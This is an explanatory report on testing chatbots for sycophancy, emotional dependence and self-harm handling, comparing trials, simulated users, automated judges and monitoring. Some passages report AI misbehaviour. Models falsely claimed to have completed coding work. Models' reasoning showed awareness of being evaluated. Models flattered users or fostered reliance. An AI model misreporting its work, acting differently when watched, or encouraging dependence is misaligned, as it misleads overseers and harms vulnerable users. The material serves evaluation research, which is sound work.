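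The same formula helps interpret trials that find no effect. The OpenAI and MIT trial had about 327 people in each of its text, neutral voice and engaging voice groups, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between groups, before any adjustment for earlier scores. It could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on social satisfaction.

Using each user's outcome as a separate reward doesn't avoid the problem. Over a month, events such as a new job, a bereavement or a reconciliation affect a user's questionnaire score far more than the model does. Random assignment balances these causes across large groups but leaves them in each person's score. If the two versions differ by 0.1 standard deviations and scores are normally distributed, a random user of the better version has a better outcome than a random user of the worse one only about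 53% of the time. Training on such pairs would mostly reward luck, and credit for each score would still have to be divided among hundreds of replies.

Users also drop out of long studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 responded to a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, though this is again only a correlation, because users chose how to use the chatbot. At that response rate, a developer would have to start with about 4,230 people per version to end with 1,570. Starting with more people wouldn't make those who remain typical. Some people may drop out because the chatbot upset them and others because they no longer need it. Even among the 439 who responded, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. A statistical correction can reduce the resulting bias, but only if its assumptions about the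 missing people are right.

Averages can hide harm to a small group of users. OpenAI found in its usage data that even among heavy users of voice mode, only a small group had emotionally expressive conversations much of the time. It warns that effects on such a group may not show up in overall trends. If a new version of a model doubled the rate of severe dependence from 1 in 1,000 users to 2 in 1,000, detecting the change would take about 23,500 people per version.

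A company with hundreds of millions of users could find enough people for such a study. It would still need their consent and their answers, and it would have to keep each version of the model unchanged for a month or more while competitors released new ones. The results would come too slowly to guide training on individual replies, but soon enough to check whether a short-term measure used in training is a good substitute for measuring dependence itself. For example, a developer could train two versions that differ only in the penalty for encouraging exclusive attachment, assign users to them at random, and check after some weeks whether the penalty had affected how dependent users became.

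### When the model is the only one listening

Discouraging reliance can be paternalistic. An adult who likes talking to a chatbot every evening may have weighed it against the alternatives, and a company that knows him only from his messages has little basis for overruling him. The objection is stronger for isolated people, because advice to call a friend is useless to someone who has no friends, and it may hurt them.

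Sending people elsewhere can also mean sending them to worse advice. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports that frontier models outperformed crowdsourced human advisers on single questions about well-being. It also warns that people may stop asking one another for advice, and recommends that AI advice encourage contact with others where possible and appropriate. Making a model colder can also leave people feeling worse. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions.

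In the trial, a month with a warm model brought no measurable gain in emotional or social health, so toning down a model's claims of friendship probably takes little of lasting value from the average user. This is less clear for isolated people, because the trial sampled the general population. Someone with no other support could gain more from a warm model than most people do, but could also become dependent on it sooner.

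The objection is weak against a rule against telling users they need nobody else, because that rule withholds no help. It is much stronger against cutting conversations short or answering distress with only a helpline number. For practical tasks, the model can often just ask whether the person wants to learn or wants the work done.

Asking users what they want is less reliable with emotional support, because the wish to continue may itself come from the attachment. Kirk and colleagues found that people who were sadder at parting also intended to seek more AI companionship. An answer from the first week is therefore more reliable than one from the tenth, though the user must be free to change it. For example, someone who has just moved to a new town might agree at the start that the model should listen whenever he needs it and also keep asking whether he has found a choir.

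## How are these traits tested, and how far can simulated users be trusted?

A tester has to watch more than one reply to find out whether a model keeps asking about the choir. Longer tests cost more, so developers and researchers use several designs. The table lists seven, starting with the cheapest.

| Design | What the tester does | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transcript | Scores one new reply to an existing conversation | A false account of something in the transcript, or failure to recover from a bad start | Habits that build up over the model's own replies |
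| Scripted pressure | Sends every model the same objections | Giving in to insistence | Arguments that respond to the model's answers |
| Simulated user | Has a second model answer each reply | Escalation within a conversation | Anything real people do that the simulator doesn't |
| Branches | Copies a conversation and changes one message | Which message caused a change | Effects on real people, who can't go back |
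| Repeated sessions | Starts new sessions with stored notes | Reversed advice and false accounts of old sessions | Changes in a real user's habits and skills |
| Monitoring | Searches real conversations for faults | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Causes, and anything that happens outside the chat |
| Randomised trial | Assigns people to different versions | Effects on people | Rare harms, and effects that appear after the trial |

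Cheaper tests are still needed alongside expensive trials with people, because those trials can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of including no one it affects.

### Fixed transcripts and scripts

A tester can reuse a fixed transcript and needs only one new reply from each model. This design works well for testing honesty about earlier statements, because the evidence is in the transcript. It can also reveal much more than a test with single messages. For *Protecting well-being of users*, Anthropic had Claude models take over older conversations about suicide and self-harm. Opus 4.5 scored 91%, Sonnet 4.5 scored 73%, and Opus 4.1 scored 36%, although the three scored almost the same on single messages.

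A related test has the model do the earlier work itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models make misleading claims in their final message after a coding task, such as falsely saying that they completed an action or that work is still running in the background. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to draw out dishonesty, so the ratio is more informative than either model's rate.

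Testers often build fixed tests from conversations that existing models handled badly, which favours newer models. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that scores on the company's first test of emotional reliance, which used deliberately hard cases, rose from 0.507 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 0.976 for the October version. This selection effect may explain part of the rise. A score that high also leaves little room to measure later improvements.

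A scripted test sends every model the same series of user messages. This makes models easy to compare, but the script can't adapt to their answers. If the third message is "But you just said the flat was worth more", it makes no sense to a model that never said so. Real users also drop arguments that fail and try others. SPINE and FIGS, the tests of sycophancy under pressure, therefore have an advantage because they use a simulated user.

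### OpenAI's August 2026 update

OpenAI tested its ChatGPT update of 6 August 2026 with both fixed transcripts and simulated users. The fixed tests, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), check whether the model's final reply breaks the company's policies. In the tests with simulated users, which OpenAI calls dynamic, the user is realistic but adversarial, and the course of the conversation depends on the model's replies. The score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with the policies.

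The table compares the new GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant.

| Test | Predecessor | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, fixed | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Self-harm, dynamic | 0.967 | 0.901 |
| Emotional reliance, fixed, with standards for under-18s | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Emotional reliance, dynamic | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Mental health, dynamic | 0.991 | 0.981 |

On self-harm, the two models did almost equally well in the fixed test. In the dynamic test, the share of messages that broke the policies tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. A developer with only the fixed test would have missed this increase, which OpenAI calls statistically significant. OpenAI considers the models largely comparable on the other two dynamic tests. The emotional reliance score fell, but it had already varied between 0.965 and 0.989 across four earlier versions, so some of the fall may be ordinary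 variation.

The self-harm comparison could be biased in either direction. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which should favor the newer model. But OpenAI also credits the dynamic tests with helping it improve its models, and the self-harm score rose from 0.852 in May to 0.967 in June. The June version may therefore have been unusually good at this kind of test.

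OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three dynamic tests, while the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did not differ significantly from the models they replaced.

Anthropic's results for single messages and for conversations have also differed. In its tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Claude Opus 5 performed in line with Opus 4.8 in multi-turn testing and gave fewer failed or borderline replies in a new multi-turn test about elections, though Anthropic considered some of Opus 5's replies too long and detailed for conversations about reducing harm. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), an outside study of teenagers' use of chatbots for mental health support, warns that strong performance on single messages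 hides failures over several turns.

### From passing replies to passing conversations

A score of 0.961 sounds high, but it counts messages, and users have whole conversations. Suppose a conversation contains 20 replies and each reply has the same independent chance of breaking the policies. The chance that all 20 comply is then

0.961²⁰ ≈ 0.45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.989²⁰ ≈ 0.80 for its predecessor.

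On self-harm, the same calculation gives 12% and 51%.

The replies are unlikely to be independent, however. Some simulated users are harder to handle than others, and a bad reply stays in the transcript, where it may lead the model to continue in the same manner. Bad replies therefore tend to cluster in some conversations, so more conversations have none than if the replies were independent.

In 1,000 conversations of 20 replies each, a score of 0.961 means 780 bad replies and a score of 0.989 means 220. The table shows how many conversations would contain no bad replies under different assumptions.

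| How the bad replies are spread | Clean conversations at 0.961 | Clean conversations at 0.989 |
|---|---|---|
| No more than one per conversation | 22% | 78% |
| Independently | 45% | 80% |
| One run of five in each affected conversation | 84% | 96% |
| Every reply bad in each affected conversation | 96% | 99% |

These ranges overlap, so the two scores don't establish which model had more conversations with a bad reply. If the newer model gave bad replies throughout a few conversations, while the older one gave a single bad reply in each of many, the newer model would have affected fewer users, though probably more seriously. A developer could settle this by publishing the share of conversations with no bad replies and the typical length of a run of bad replies.

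Clustering also makes differences between models harder to detect. If replies in the same conversation have a correlation of ρ, a test with *N* replies in conversations of *m* replies has about as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent replies. With *m* = 20 and ρ = 0.2, 2,000 replies are worth only about 417.

An average also hides how a model's behaviour changes during a conversation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how ChatGPT responds to delusional and conspiratorial thinking, reports that conversations with almost the same average level of a behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn. A model that flatters a user at first and then corrects itself can get the same average as one that starts well and becomes steadily more flattering.

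### How simulated users differ from people

All the dynamic scores depend on how the simulated user behaves. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the people they were meant to represent. 530 people from 52 countries each talked to four versions of Llama about topics including their values and emotional wellbeing, for at least two minutes per set of conversations. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment, using the person's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and how they wanted an AI to behave.

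A grader model scored the users' messages from 1 to 10. Relationship-seeking here means treating the model as a companion, for example by asking for its opinions.

| Trait of the user's messages | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy towards the model | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |

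The models were also more sycophantic with simulated users than with real ones, by 0.41 points on average. But when a real user became one point more sycophantic, the model's next reply tended to be 0.15 points more sycophantic, whereas with a simulated user it tended to be 0.08 points less sycophantic. Relationship-seeking followed the same pattern, rising 0.14 points with real users and falling 0.08 with simulated ones. A simulated test can therefore overstate how sycophantic a model is on average and still miss how the model and a real user encourage each other.

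This mutual encouragement was weak in the average conversation. A rise of 0.15 points in the model's sycophancy predicted a rise of less than 0.01 in the real user's next message, so it would escalate little over five turns. These figures are associations from short conversations with a general group of people, and a few vulnerable users could respond much more strongly.

Simulated users also varied less than real users, and the difference was greatest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people varied the most. Simulated users favoured familiar debates such as remote work, while only real users raised some sensitive subjects, such as abortion. A hundred simulated conversations about loneliness may therefore cover a much smaller range of situations than a hundred real ones.

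The simulation's overall ranking of the four models matched the human ranking, and its estimates of the models' strengths had a correlation of 0.98 with those from people. But it identified a given person's favourite model only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own numerical ratings identified the model they ranked first 69% of the time. Simulated users can therefore help a developer choose between clearly different models, but they are much less reliable for finding out how a model affects a particular kind of person.

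The differences between real and simulated users also matter for training. Real users were more likely to rank a model first if it was more relationship-seeking, but simulated users didn't show this preference. A developer who relied on the simulation could conclude that training on user approval wouldn't strengthen this trait, and then see it grow when training on real ratings. A model trained with chatty, appreciative simulated users also gets little practice with people who write in fragments and ignore its questions.

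Using real people doesn't fix the problem of short-term approval. Kirk and colleagues found that models trained on people's preferences were 0.50 points more sycophantic and 0.63 points more relationship-seeking than models without that training. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after the researchers accounted for length. They gave these ratings after only a few turns.

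### Simulators trained on human conversations

Kirk and colleagues used an older model with a simple prompt, so better simulators might behave more like people. A more capable chat model won't necessarily be a better simulator, because developers train chat models to be clear and cooperative, and users are often neither. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with real and simulated users. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real users, 82–84% when any of three frontier models played the user, and 48–49% with two small models that had no special training as users. Simulators built for the purpose came closer, bringing the agent's success rate within 10.3 points of its rate with real users.

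Phan and colleagues trained a simulator, MIMESIS, to write the user's side of human conversations, partly using people's accounts of why they had sent a message and what they thought of the reply. They then trained it to show 13 realistic habits, such as gradually changing the requirements or failing to answer a clarifying question. On a test of how closely simulated conversations resemble real ones, the 9-billion-parameter version scored 94.0, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5.

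They then trained agents with either MIMESIS or GPT-5.5 playing the user, and tested them with nine other simulators. Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5. The MIMESIS-trained agents did better with all nine, so they hadn't simply learned the quirks of one simulator. But no people took part in this comparison, so the gain with real users is unknown. Phan and colleagues describe a study by Suh and colleagues in which 283 people tested assistants trained with different simulators.

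*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A simulated conversation counts as valid only if it conveys at least 80% of what the user wants, ends properly, passes basic quality checks and reads as if a person wrote the user's messages. Real conversations met this standard 80.2% of the time. The paper's trained simulator, UserLM-2.0, met it 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 6.7% for a prompted GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks with seven requirements, real conversations met it 82% of the time and UserLM-2.0 13%.

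The test of naturalness was also fairly lenient, since a conversation had to fool only one of three detectors. A detector trained to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average probability of 9% of being real, compared with 96% for real conversations.

Real users also reveal their wishes more gradually than simulated ones. They gave 56% of their requirements in the first message, compared with 70–77% for two models prompted to act as users. This matters for testing consistency, because a user who says everything at the start rarely gives the model being tested a reason to revise its advice later.

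Better training can also make a simulated user more consistent. In *MUSE*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rewarded a Chinese-language simulator for sounding human, keeping to its profile and staying coherent, and averaged the scores over the whole conversation. But a fixed profile is a poor model of someone whose habits are changing. These simulators learn how people write and pursue a task by training on conversations. To imitate growing dependence, they would also need data on what the same people did weeks later.

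### Can a model judge a long transcript?

Even with a realistic simulated user, the judge's mistakes can distort the results. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, independently of one another, it will flag at least one reply in about 18% of good 20-reply conversations. False alarms could even account for the entire gap between a score of 0.989 and a perfect 1. Comparing two models is safer if the judge makes the same mistakes with both, but its mistakes may differ when one model writes longer replies or uses a different tone.

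Repeating a grader's judgement is a weak check of its accuracy. In *PRISM-X*, the grader's scores for traits such as sycophancy had correlations above 0.88 between runs. This consistency rules out much random error, but a grader can make the same mistake every time.

Judges can also respond to things unrelated to behaviour, such as the order in which they see conversations. When GPT-4o ranked four transcripts of real conversations, which Kirk and colleagues had shuffled, it put the first one it read at the top 33.8% of the time and the last one 15.0%. After holding the conversations itself, it chose the first 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%. People chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Shuffling the order for every judgement and averaging the results removes this bias from the comparison between models, though individual judgements remain unreliable.

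Training on a judge's scores can make such errors worse. Gul and colleagues used a language model to reward their simulator for sounding natural. Depending on the scoring method, 14% or 25% of the resulting conversations passed the naturalness test, compared with 42% when they gave no reward for naturalness. When they instead used a detector that they regularly retrained on new conversations, the pass rate rose to 72%.

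Human experts provide a more independent check. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, an updated GPT-5 scored 92% compliance on an automated test of difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5. Experts who reviewed the updated model's replies found 39% fewer undesired responses than with GPT-4o. These results don't contradict each other, since they use different comparison models, but the automated gain can't replace the experts' review.

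For consistency and honesty, a tester can give the judge a narrower task than rating the whole transcript. The judge could first list every recommendation the model made, with its turn number, and then compare the model's later accounts of those recommendations with the list. A person can check such a list much faster than a single score for a 40-turn conversation.

### Branches and repeated sessions

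A dynamic test may show that a model changed its advice at turn 12 without showing why. To find out, a tester can copy the conversation up to turn 11 and continue it in different ways. For example, the flat's seller could mention the leak in one branch and only express disappointment in another. The model should lower its estimate only in the first branch. The tester has to run each branch several times, because a model may answer the same message differently each time.

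Luo and colleagues' test of secret numbers was a simple form of branching. Branching also works well for testing honesty, because a tester can ask the model what it advised without affecting the rest of the conversation. But it works only for the model's side of the conversation, and a simulated user's later reactions are only as realistic as the simulator.

Testing across sessions requires stored notes as well as a simulated user. For Ana's case, a tester could run the four sessions in order, let the product's memory feature write its notes, and keep the full transcripts separately. In the last session, the simulated Ana asks what the model has advised since the first. The tester can compare the answer with the transcripts to see whether it is accurate. If it isn't, comparing it with the notes shows whether the model or the memory system was at fault. Repeating the test with the full transcripts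 available to the model would show how much better it does with a complete record.

Bensal and colleagues' tests of memory systems cover part of this, since they carry a user's misconception into a later question. OpenAI's dynamic tests, including those it used for GPT-6, still simulate single conversations. OpenAI has also tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. This could help the model recognise a risk that isn't clear from any single session. But it doesn't check whether the model gives the same advice in March and April, or tells the truth about what it said in March.

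Even a perfect test of this kind could show how a model treats a dependent user, but not whether it makes real users dependent. If a simulated treasurer has forgotten how to do a budget, it is because somebody wrote that into the simulation.

### Testing the product people use

Testers usually connect to a model through its programming interface, which may leave out instructions, memory and safeguards that the finished product includes. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both this interface and the ordinary chat interface, in 56 conversations of 20 turns. The results differed greatly between the two interfaces. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 showed less sycophancy, escalation and reinforcement of delusions than ChatGPT-4o, though the paper still reports substantial problems in updated models. Anthropic likewise found that the safety instructions it gives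 Claude Opus 5 on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests, in both single messages and longer conversations.

This may be one reason OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed. The company ran its benchmarks without the safeguards used in ChatGPT. When it tested the model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI had no explanation for the gap when it released the model, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate.

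The simulated users may also have created situations that are rare in practice, or the bad replies may have increased without the monitoring picking them up. The published results can't separate these explanations. The difference matters because users were protected if the safeguards caught the bad replies, but the reassuring online result means little if the monitoring missed them.

Monitoring can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a bad reply about self-harm, and an update triples that rate. With a perfect detector, a developer would need about 785,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase. If the detector wrongly flags one clean conversation in 1,000, the number rises to about 40 million. A small trial before release can't collect that many conversations, though a large service eventually can.

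Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When OpenAI had models redo about 50,000 of its own coding tasks in simulation, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.8% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.6%, compared with 0.75% in the original work. These tasks did not involve chat users, but a simulated user who writes in polished paragraphs could also reveal that a conversation is a test. Monitoring real use avoids this problem, but it can't show what users would have done with a different model.

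### Trials with people

Testing whether a model manipulates people requires studying its effect on people as well as its text. A test with simulated users shows what changes the simulator's responses, which may not be what changes a person's mind. A test with human participants should measure both how often the model uses illegitimate means and how much it changes people's beliefs or choices compared with a control group. Both measures are needed because a model may flatter constantly without changing anyone's mind, or may change someone's decision by leaving out one fact.

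For example, a tester could ask people to choose between jobs at two fictional firms after talking to a model. One group's model mentions the long hours at both firms, and the other's mentions them only at the first. If 50% of the first group and 60% of the second choose the second firm, the omission has changed about one decision in ten. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 385 people per group. The tester must tell participants afterwards what the model left out.

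Researchers have run experiments of this general kind, such as Shen and colleagues' work on agents with hidden incentives. The 2026 Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, which used impossible suggestions, tested something closer to unthinking reliance. Such tests can show that a model can influence people when a researcher sets it up to do so, but monitoring is needed to measure how often an ordinary model would try to in ordinary use.

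Developers can also use trials to check whether the cheaper tests measure the right thing. For example, a developer could run a dynamic test of emotional reliance on the versions of Llama from the month-long trial. The moderately warm version, which produced the most attachment, should score worst. If the warmest version scored worst instead, the developer would know that the test was measuring how affectionate the replies sounded rather than how attached people became.
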